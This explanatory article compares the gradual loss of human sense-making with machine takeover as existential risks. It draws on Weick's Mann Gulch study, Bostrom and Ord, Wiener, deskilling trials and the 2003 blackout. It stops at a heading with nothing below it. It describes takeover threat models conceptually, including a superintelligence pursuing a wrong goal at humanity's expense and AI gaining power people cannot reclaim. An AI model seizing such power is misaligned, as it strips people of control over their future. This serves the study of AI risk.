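# Loss of human sense-making and machine takeover compared as existential risks

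## What sense-making, existential risk and machine takeover mean

Loss of human sense-making and machine takeover are two ways automation, especially artificial intelligence (AI), might do lasting damage to humanity. Sense-making is the process by which one or more people notice what is happening, explain it, and use the explanation to act and correct mistakes. A loss of sense-making is a lasting decline in people's ability to understand and act on the complex systems they depend on, such as power grids, markets, hospitals and governments. In a machine takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Some writers consider the loss of sense-making the greater danger, some consider machine takeover the greater danger, and others treat the two as one process.

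"Sense-making" comes from the study of organisations and usually concerns a crew or company in trouble, while "existential risk" comes from philosophy and usually concerns the end of humanity. The two fields developed separately.

### Sense-making and the Mann Gulch fire

Karl Weick, an American organisational theorist, brought the idea of sense-making into his field in the late 1960s. Most of his colleagues were studying how managers choose between options. Weick was more interested in an earlier stage, in which people come to believe they are in a particular kind of situation, because they have no options to choose between until they have done so.

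His best-known example is the forest fire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Weick (1993) re-examined the deaths in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed at the gulch at 4:10 p.m. Their radio smashed on impact. Jim Harrison, a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, joined them. The spotters on the aircraft had judged the fire a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround and isolate by ten o'clock the next morning.

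The men interpreted everything they saw in the next hour and a half in light of that expectation. The flames on the south slope looked intense, but the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with Harrison, and one of the crew was taking photographs, so the men assumed the fire wasn't serious. Dodge had sent the crew across to the north side of the gulch and down towards the river, where they would be safe. At about 5:40 he returned to the head of the line, and soon afterwards he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. The men had not seen this when he turned them round and led them up a very steep slope, away from the river. Flames 30 feet high moved towards them through tall dry grass at 610 feet a minute. Dodge shouted to them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in front of them and told them to lie down in the patch it had burnt, where the main fire would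 find no fuel, but nobody did. Two men, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge, Dodge survived by lying in the ashes, and the other 13 died.

Weick attributed the disaster to two collapses that reinforced each other. The fire stopped fitting the crew's picture of a 10:00 fire, and they had no other picture to replace it. The crew's organization also broke down. Ordinarily the leader at the front sized up the situation, and his deputy at the rear repeated the orders and checked that everyone understood them. While the deputy, William Hellman, was leading the line, nobody did his job at the back, and the gaps between the men widened. The order to drop tools made things worse, since a firefighter running from a fire without his tools may well wonder whether he is still a firefighter. By the time Dodge pointed at his escape fire, the men thought he was mad. Weick called such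 a moment a "cosmology episode", in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and their means of rebuilding it. He took from Freud the view that a group falls apart before it panics, and he observed that all three survivors had kept some tie to others. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and Dodge kept thinking as the crew's foreman.

This is rather thin evidence of what the men were thinking. Maclean began to collect documents only in 1976, long after Dodge's death, and he found that Sallee and Rumsey remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than the minutes after. Any account of what the dead men believed is inference, and Weick wrote only that they "may have felt" the loss of meaning he described. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post on Weick's influence, raises the same doubt, noting that a great deal of theory and management advice rests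 on his case studies, which may not be right. Researchers have continued to use the idea anyway. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) applies it to an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013.

Weick drew the general lesson that an organisation can be good at making decisions and still fail because its members have no workable picture of what they are deciding about.

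### Four steps and three levels

Weick did not break sense-making into stages, but four steps are enough for asking what automation does to it.

- **Notice.** Somebody has to register that something has changed. At Mann Gulch only Dodge saw the fire jump the gulch.
- **Explain.** The observation has to fit some account of what is going on. The crew saw the flames perfectly well and explained them away.
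- **Act.** An explanation is useful only if it reaches people who can do something with it. Dodge had a correct account of the fire and a way to survive it, and he could not get anyone else to follow him.
- **Correct.** People compare what happened with what they expected, and change the explanation or the action. The crew had several chances to do so and took none of them in time.

Correction depends on information as much as on power, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like a matter of power alone. Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action. He compared a person who lacks feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. In the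 same way, people may have an off switch within reach and not know when to use it until it is too late.

Each step can fail for an individual, an organisation or a society. An individual relies on skill and attention, as when a pilot senses that the aircraft is slowing or a doctor doubts a test result. An organisation adds roles, orders and records, which its members use to pool what they see. A society relies on science, schools, courts, the press and elections, and most people take most of what they know on trust. Wiener described science as a process of understanding and control so long that fifty years in it are like a day in one person's life. No scientist can survey more than a small part of it.

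Sense-making can fail at one level without failing at the next. The crew at Mann Gulch stopped working as a group within minutes, yet the Forest Service learned from the fire. It later gave crews backup radios and better physical conditioning, taught them to light escape fires, and put their safety ahead of putting the fire out. However, Weick, citing Maclean, reports that the Forest Service scattered and classified most of the documents, and that a member of its inquiry team persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. Even so, the Forest Service was outside the gulch and had the time and means to ask what had gone wrong. If a whole society suffered a lasting loss of sense-making, there would be nobody outside it to hold an inquiry.

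### Existential and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope, intensity and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A risk's probability affects how much it should worry people, but not whether it is existential.

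Bostrom's word "terminal" runs together how bad a harm is and how long it lasts. Separating the two leaves three tests that an existential risk must meet:

- **Scope:** the harm falls on humanity as a whole.
- **Severity:** it ends human life, or destroys most of what humanity could have become.
- **Permanence:** there is no way back.

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends mostly on whether the damage is permanent. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, and even a temporary worldwide "dark ages" as endurable. The last example is the closest to a loss of sense-making. A general decline in understanding, however bad, is not an existential catastrophe if later generations can recover from it.

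The philosopher Toby Ord also focused on lost potential. The second chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Ord wrote that to lose this potential is to get locked into a bad set of futures. He distinguished three forms of catastrophe: humanity might go extinct, civilisation might collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation might survive but be locked into a terrible form with little or no value. The third form, an unrecoverable dystopia, matters a good deal here because a loss of understanding could be complete without killing anyone.

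A global catastrophe is very great worldwide harm from which recovery remains possible. Writers have not agreed on a threshold. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book, Ord mentioned one proposed threshold, a single disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of all people alive. The Black Death may have met it, killing between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse. The 1918 influenza reached almost every part of the globe and killed a few per cent of the world's people. Ord did not regard either as an existential risk. A death toll is an awkward measure of a loss of understanding, though, because the damage might first appear in decisions that nobody can check.

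*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category if humanity survives it. That is a fair account of how he classifies recoverable horrors, although he did add that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. It is less fair to suggest that only extinction counts, because his definition also covers futures in which people live on with their prospects permanently cut down, which he called "crunches". It also covers "whimpers", in which a far more advanced civilisation arises but then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost disappeared. If a loss of sense-making can be an existential catastrophe in its own right, it would have to be a slow one of this kind.

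### Machine takeover

A machine takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. "Decisive" means that people can no longer overrule the systems or take the power back. "Against its will" distinguishes a takeover from ordinary delegation, in which people hand over a task but could still reclaim it. Bostrom's 2002 list includes an early version under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence. In it, people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and mistakenly give it the wrong goal, which it has the power to pursue at their expense. His example, which involves no malice, is a machine set to solve a mathematical problem that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked the question. A takeover doesn't have to end in extinction, since people might survive under machine rule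 with no prospect of recovering control. Like a loss of sense-making, a takeover is a possible cause of existential catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself.

### Where the comparison came from

Wiener's 1960 article already describes both dangers. He argued against the common opinion that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain under human control. People had used that opinion to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener conceded that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but said this may happen long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He cited existing checkers (draughts) programs that adjusted their play from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener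 thought the designer of such a program loses an effective grasp of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

He also gave a more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in while a machine is running, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He thought that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines became more capable, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As an example, he supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master.

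Forty years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought an argument about dependence to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He quoted at length a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

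Kaczynski started from the assumption that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He expected people to drift into dependence on the machines, rather than hand over power on purpose or have the machines seize it. As society and its problems grow more complex, people let machines make more of the decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for anyone to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also allowed that a tiny human elite might keep control of the large systems, with everybody else becoming superfluous.

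The drift he described does not fit the definitions neatly. It is not a takeover, because nobody's will is overridden at any step, but it ends with machines in charge and people unable to change that. When Joy raised such scenarios with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy himself most feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread out of control.

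The term "sense-making", as used in this comparison, owes much of its popularity to "War on Sensemaking", a series of online films featuring the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, the first of which went viral. In the synopsis of Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking V*, the producers call people's growing inability to make sense of the world "an existential problem" and present sense-making as essential to a functioning society. They do not define "existential" there or claim that the damage would be permanent, which Bostrom and Ord would require of an existential risk. The film's proposed remedy is the Consilience Project, a new effort that Schmachtenberger introduces as a way to repair sense-making while people still can.

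## How reliance on automation weakens human skill

Kaczynski imagined a whole society drifting into dependence on its machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar trap in a single control room. She was writing about process industries, where a computer runs the plant under normal conditions. Designers may think human operators are unreliable and want to remove them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

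An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent long enough watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Something unusual has probably happened when the operator has to take over, so Bainbridge argued that he needs to be more skilled than average.

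An operator's knowledge also fades when it isn't used. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Someone who has not been running the plant lacks a feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

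Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 1983, employers were relying on skills that the people monitoring automated plants had gained by once running them by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that later operators would have no chance to acquire those skills.

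Her paper is a few pages of reasoning built on scattered studies, and she did not test the argument as a whole. Researchers have since tested parts of it on doctors, programmers and members of the public.

### Bias, decay and failure to learn

A radiologist might miss a tumour on a scan that a computer has marked as clear for several reasons. She may have been able to see it but deferred to the computer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own evidence, which takes effect at once and can occur without any loss of skill. She may once have been good at spotting such tumours but lost the skill after years of relying on the computer to check scans first. Or she may have trained with the computer from the start and never learned to spot them. The term "deskilling" covers the last two cases.

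The patient is equally badly off in each case, but the remedies differ. A radiologist biased by the computer's output may do better as soon as the computer is switched off. One whose skill has decayed needs practice, and one who never learned needs a teacher who can still do the work. Failure to learn is therefore the effect most likely to outlast the people it first affects.

### Automation bias among radiologists

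In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had supplied the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

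*Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), a summary on the website Breastcancer.org, reports how radiologists graded mammograms when AI advice was right and when it was wrong. The least experienced graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for those with moderate experience, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for the very experienced. The two less experienced groups had 11 people each, and the most experienced group had only five. The summary's claim that experience "didn't matter" does not fit these figures. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the least experienced, although even they misgraded more than half of the images when the advice was wrong.

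Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The advice in the experiment was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Because the radiologists had advice on every image, the experiment compares good advice with bad, and some of the gap presumably comes from good advice raising their scores.

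*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI system. On some scans, the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. This hints that expertise protects against bad advice, but nine readers are too few to conclude that experts are immune.

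A missing warning can mislead people as much as a false one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes when they use it. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked unaided and 39 per cent when they had the AI.

People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. But a widely used AI system can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals on the same day, whereas human colleagues are more likely to make different mistakes.

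### Decay among Polish endoscopists

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Sánchez describes its design and results. Doctors at four centres in Poland had begun to use AI that detects possible adenomas during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after.

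The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be small or large. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

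Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, for example, the unaided examinations would look worse even if no doctor had lost skill. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Doctors who had got used to an alert may instead have been looking less carefully, a habit that might be easy to break. Sánchez calls the result an early signal and found no other direct study of this kind in medicine. However, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a research overview written largely at Google, cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which productivity rose early on but expertise gradually eroded.

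The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of the AI while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, the AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and in another of 1,058 patients from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. By a rough calculation across these different trials, a hospital that used the AI in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of its colonoscopies would still find more adenomas overall, even if the whole six-point drop were real. The lost skill would matter when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

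### Skills that people never learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who did not yet have the skill being tested. Their 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant while completing two coding tasks with Trio, and then everyone took a quiz without it.

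Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, reports that the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though news reports describe it as a 17 per cent drop. It equals 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a fairly large effect. The tasks took about 23 minutes with the assistant and 25 without it, which was not a significant difference.

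The largest gap was on debugging, which means noticing that code is wrong and explaining why. Both are steps of sense-making, and engineers need them to check an AI's code.

The engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) rightly treats only the average difference between engineers with and without the assistant as causal, because access was assigned at random but the engineers chose how to use it. The more curious ones may have asked more conceptual questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

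The experiment covered one programming library, Trio, in one short session. An engineer who needed Trio for her job might well go back and learn it properly. The result is more worrying for beginners who use an AI assistant for everything from their first week onward, but the experiment did not follow any such beginners.

### Worse performance and less persistence

Two papers from 2025 made broader claims about AI and thinking. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that people build up "cognitive debt" when they write essays with an AI assistant. Michael Gerlich linked AI use to weaker critical thinking and to cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues point out that Kosmyna's sample was small and Gerlich's evidence correlational. A small sample can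 produce a striking difference by chance. The correlation could arise because AI weakens critical thinking, or because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

Randomised trials avoid the second problem, and Liu and colleagues cite two from education. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. André Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

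Liu and colleagues then ran three trials of their own with 1,222 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. In Experiment 1, 354 people faced 15 fraction problems, which started at the level of 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. A random group of 191 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5 model beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get a correct reply. The window then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

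The people with the AI did better while they had it. On the final problems, without it, they did worse than the control group in all three experiments:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
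| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so the remaining control group was probably stronger to begin with.

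The researchers acknowledged this and designed Experiment 2 to fix it. Everyone took a short unaided pretest, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a side panel with worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and Cohen's d from 0.45 to 0.20. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

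Both gaps were larger, and statistically significant, in the reading experiment, which used practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. So there is fairly consistent evidence that people perform worse straight after losing the AI. The evidence that they give up sooner is weaker, because it comes from one experiment with a known flaw and another with only 168 people.

The instructions in Experiment 2 may also have favoured the control group. The researchers urged that group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the others to use the AI. Some of the remaining six-point gap may exist because the control group was already working on paper. About half of the gap also comes from skipped problems rather than wrong answers. Participants were paid the same whatever they wrote, so those who had used the AI may have been less willing to do fractions rather than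 less able, and they might have tried harder if something had depended on it.

In Experiment 2, 61 per cent of the AI's users said afterwards that they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This resembles the pattern among the software engineers and has the same weakness. The 12 per cent who reported not using the AI solved 89 per cent, well above the control group's 77, although neither group had any help from it. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it contained only three easy problems and evidently did not detect some difference between them.

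Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take. Working alone then feels slower than it used to, which makes asking for help more tempting next time. They also think that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. They did not test either explanation.

Liu and colleagues offer their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. This is a large claim to base on experiments with fractions and reading questions. The experiments support one early step in that process, in which help from an AI leaves people a little less ready to do without it. They do not show that these people lose influence over anything. Liu and colleagues also caution against treating the results as broad evidence that AI lowers ability and persistence in all tasks.

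### The calculator objection

People write things down instead of memorising them and use calculators instead of doing long division, and few would call this a decline. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes, and then responds to, the argument that people have always used objects to help them remember, calculate and coordinate, and that this has usually led to a new division of mental labour. Someone who no longer multiplies by hand, for example, may have more time to think about what the numbers mean.

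The experiments fit this view better than they might seem to, because the trials of lost or unlearned skill all tested people without the machine that had been doing the work for them. A mathematician who lost her calculator halfway through an exam would also do worse, but that wouldn't mean she had become a worse mathematician.

Gutoreva and colleagues reply that earlier tools supported separate mental functions, whereas generative AI can explain, weigh evidence and recommend what to do. A person needs those same abilities to judge whether the AI's answer is any good. They don't object to all deskilling, only to delegation without any structure that keeps people evaluating what they are told. Liu and colleagues make the more practical point that someone who never masters fractions will have trouble with algebra, no matter how good their calculator is.

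Current evidence supports both sides. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. A successful reorganisation of work should produce results like these. But in a trial of 50 physicians working through complicated written cases, those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. If the physicians had learned to think well with the tool, they should have come closer to its score alone. They may just have lacked practice with it, though, and the trial did not measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared.

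Studies of people who have used AI for years could do more to settle whether offloading reorganises thinking or weakens it. If it reorganises thinking, these people should get worse at the tasks they delegate but better at more demanding ones, such as framing a problem or catching the AI's mistakes. If it weakens thinking, they should get worse at both. Researchers would have to test them on work the AI does not do for them and plant errors in its output to see whether they notice. It would also help to know how quickly the old skill comes back. An accountant who can relearn long division in an afternoon hasn't lost much, but one who can no longer tell that a balance sheet is absurd has lost a good deal, even if her software is nearly always right.

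### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was "laughable", she wrote, they needed to practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. At one automated plant she knew of, operators already switched to manual control during the night shift unless managers were present.

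Aviation is the best-known case of such practice, and researchers in that field were also the first to describe automation bias. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that nobody can shut down when the automatic controls fail, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. She thought that well-drilled responses could give operators time, provided that they practised often on a realistic simulator. Airline pilots now routinely rehearse engine failures and other emergencies in this way, which shows that an industry can pay for regular practice of skills its staff rarely need. Their experience is a weaker guide to unforeseen emergencies because, as Bainbridge warned, a simulator cannot include unknown faults. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

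Hands-on practice is harder to justify in medicine. If AI finds adenomas in 9 to 14 more patients in every hundred, as the colonoscopy trials suggest, a doctor who works without it to maintain her skills is giving some patients a worse examination. Sánchez proposes audits of unaided competence, which would at least let a hospital check whether its doctors' skills were slipping. Warning people about AI's faults does not seem to be enough. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether the course helped.

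Designers could also change the aid so that people practise while they use it. The tutor version of GPT-4 did less harm than the ordinary one. Denton and colleagues cite emerging evidence that generative AI can support learning over time when its designers build in the right kind of guidance. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes and limits on use will help much, because users will still be tempted to ask for the answer.

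Cost is an obstacle to all of this. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in their ordinary work. Managers will also find spending on training hardest to defend for those systems.

### Permanence and whole societies

An existential catastrophe must be permanent and affect humanity as a whole, and these studies cannot show that the loss of skill meets either condition. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away. They do not know whether the effect lasted even a few hours, or whether daily use would make it larger or people would adapt. The Polish study covered three months on either side of the AI's introduction, so it cannot show whether any loss of skill was permanent. Barcaui's result with undergraduates comes closest to evidence of a durable effect,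 but it concerns coursework.

Part of the trouble is that researchers collect different information about different people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies of learning mostly involve students and novices, and can't show how a whole population uses AI or how people behave over many years. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people, mostly skilled workers, but don't show who is learning what.

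Researchers also can't measure a society's loss of skill by adding up individual losses. A society where most people had forgotten fractions might manage well if enough others still knew them and everyone could tell who did. But it might be in serious trouble if just the few people who know how to restart a power grid forgot. The worry Bainbridge reported about the next generation is even harder to test. Researchers would have to follow people who trained with AI until the colleagues who trained without it had retired, and by then they might struggle to find anyone to compare them with.

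## How systems become too opaque for the people who run them

Bainbridge's operators no longer understood their plant because they had stopped running it. Skilled people who work on a system every day can also stop understanding it if its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can investigate. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict its behaviour well enough to correct it.

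### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described two conditions that make such failures likely. The first is interactive complexity, in which faults in separate parts combine in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it.

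Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instrument readings led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

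People can usually cope with a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. A university is complex, but a timetable error can wait a few days. A dam can give way quickly, but engineers know the main ways it can fail. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, an unfamiliar fault takes a long time to diagnose, and operators have very little time. Experience helps less than usual because experts diagnose quickly by recognising something they have seen before. Perrow added that safety devices can make the problem worse, since each adds a part that can interact with the others.

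Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, including Weick, pointed out that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. They credited constant communication, overlapping roles and a habit of treating small oddities as warnings. Perrow's conditions therefore seem to make timely diagnosis difficult but not impossible.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

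On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some places in the United States had no electricity for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure to Ohio, where a utility called FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. A regional coordinator called MISO was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

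The day was hot and demand was high, but operators had handled higher demand earlier that summer. At 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, but just over an hour later it had broken apart.

| Time | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's computer model of the grid gives a bad result. An analyst fixes it, forgets to switch its automatic runs back on and goes to lunch. | MISO discovers the mistake at about 14:40. |
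| 13:31 | A large generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down. | FirstEnergy does not calculate whether its grid could survive another loss. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working. | Nobody notices. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that cut out and reconnected five minutes earlier. | FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm or record of it. |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, and then its backup. | A computer engineer gets automatic pages. The control room does not realise what has happened. |
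| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines, all of which fail because of overgrown trees. | The operators do not know that the line is out. |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line cuts out and the cascade begins. | MISO's model has been fully working again for about two minutes. |
| 16:12 | The north-eastern grid has split into isolated pieces. | |

Operators cannot watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to know where to look. When FirstEnergy's alarms stopped, the silence looked like a normal afternoon, and the company had no separate alarm for that failure. The rest of its software was still collecting valid measurements, so an operator who knew about the failure could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. According to the North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators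 began to suspect the alarm software. That left them at most about 20 minutes before the cascade.

The operators' sense-making failed first at noticing and then at explaining. Outsiders gave them some of the missing observations by telephone, but they relied on their out-of-date picture and discounted what they heard, much as the crew at Mann Gulch explained away the flames. They could still have acted. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator, Silverstein, said the trouble would have stayed in Ohio if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand, about an eighth of its load at the time. As in Wiener's warning, the operators had an off switch within reach but did not know they needed it.

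FirstEnergy's own failures contributed to the blackout, along with the complexity of the system. The Task Force found that the company had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies, had let trees grow into its lines, and had never done the studies that would have revealed how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was. A more careful company would probably have avoided the blackout. But even excellent operators would have had trouble responding to a line failure that had triggered no alarm, and once the cascade began, they had about six minutes to respond to events that the Task Force later took seven and a half months to explain.

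People did learn from the failure. According to the news outlet BTW Media, the repairs included a new control system at FirstEnergy, rules for communication between its computer staff and operators, and a way to cut off demand quickly. Congress and the federal energy regulator also made reliability standards mandatory.

### Intellectual debt

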